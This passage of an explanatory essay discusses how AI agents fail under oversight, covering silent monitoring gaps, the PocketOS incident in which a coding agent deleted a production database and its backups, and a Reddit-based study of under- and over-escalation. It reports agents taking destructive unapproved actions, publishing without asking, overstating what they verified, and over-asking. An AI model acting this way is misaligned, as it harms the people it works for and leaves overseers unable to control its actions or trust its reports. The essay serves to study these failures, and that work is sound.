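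| No audit had failed | The audit had stopped running | The assumption list is empty because the agent never looked for gaps |
| A certain share of checks had passed | The report left out checks that gave no result | The agent says every assumption is confirmed, but counts only those it noticed |
| A task had failed and needed repair | The task was legitimate and merely slow | A reviewing agent "corrects" totals that were right |

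The third failure is easy to overlook. If five of a system's 20 checks silently stop and 14 of the remaining 15 pass, the report would show a pass rate of 93%, although only 70% of all the checks had passed. The fourth failure did the most damage because the monitor had permission to act on its mistake, and it repeatedly started an automatic repair that disrupted the platform.

The operator came to distrust tests that had never failed. To check one, she had the fault recreated deliberately and made sure that the test failed. The shop owner could check an assumption list in a similar way, by giving the agent a small task with a known gap and seeing whether the gap appears in the list. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that they addressed 69 of 84 items, though this comparison didn't measure how well the checks worked.

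Evidence from one person and one platform can't show that this arrangement prevents defects, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that it does. The operator also helped create the system she described, so her account may be too favourable. The failures she reported are probably the most reliable part, since she had little reason to invent them.

### An explanation after the damage

In April 2026, the agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer. According to Crane, a single command to the company's hosting provider took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a list of the safety rules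 it had broken.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* relies on the same post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, adds that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution. Crane also had an interest in how people divided the blame, and his post attributes the loss to failures at two suppliers.

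The agent explained itself clearly, but only after the deletion and only because somebody asked. An entry written just before the command wouldn't have prevented the loss, because nobody could have read it and responded in nine seconds. Crane could have prevented the loss only by making the agent wait or by limiting what it could delete. A backup that the same command couldn't reach would have let Crane restore what was deleted.

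The agent's list of broken rules may still help the company decide what to change. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusation. The list also shows that stating a rule in an agent's instructions doesn't enforce it. The operator of the healthcare platform didn't rely on instructions to protect the production data, since her agents had no access to it.

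### Asking too little and asking too much

The PocketOS case is an extreme example of what *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) calls under-escalation, in which an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking for permission when it should have. An agent over-escalates when it asks for confirmation but should clearly have gone ahead.

Mittal and colleagues looked for such failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, three centred on coding tools and the rest on AI agents and models in general. They developed 23 categories and used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to sort the posts. It found 6,623 reports of failures, of which 276 described under-escalation and 81 over-escalation. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, the model was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that the human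 labellers had found.

Reports of agents asking too little outnumber reports of agents asking too much by three to one. This ratio is an unreliable measure of how often each happens, because people are more likely to write a post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a category and how many participants had experienced it.

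The examples also need careful handling because the quotations from Reddit are paraphrases and the survey's short stories, though believable, do not record single events. GPT-5.1 based the stories on groups of 10 to 15 real reports, changing the details so that nobody could trace the reports. In one story, an agent finishes a small code change and immediately publishes it to the shared copy without asking. In another, an agent with permission to edit keeps presenting new versions of its plan.

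Participants rated over-escalation as one of the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered under-escalation both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 categories, they expected more serious failures to be harder to spot. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and many were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Still, the ratings suggest that an occasional needless question would bother these users less than an unapproved action.

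An unstated guess about a time zone would often fall outside both categories, because writing a query is neither consequential in itself nor hard to reverse. The closest category covers agents that express too much confidence, and its definition includes failing to flag assumptions. Thirteen of the 17 people who rated this category had experienced the problem. The category also includes confident wrong answers, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fail to flag a guess.

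At the start of the survey, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the stories, participants recognised every category from experience. Surveys that rely on unprompted memory therefore probably undercount these failures. Even with good prompts, people can't report an agent's guesses that they never discovered.

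Many participants had changed how they worked after a failure, most often by giving the agent better instructions. Those whose agents had misreported what they had done tended to check the work themselves. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond the task, now reads the changed lines before accepting anything instead of relying on the agent's summary.
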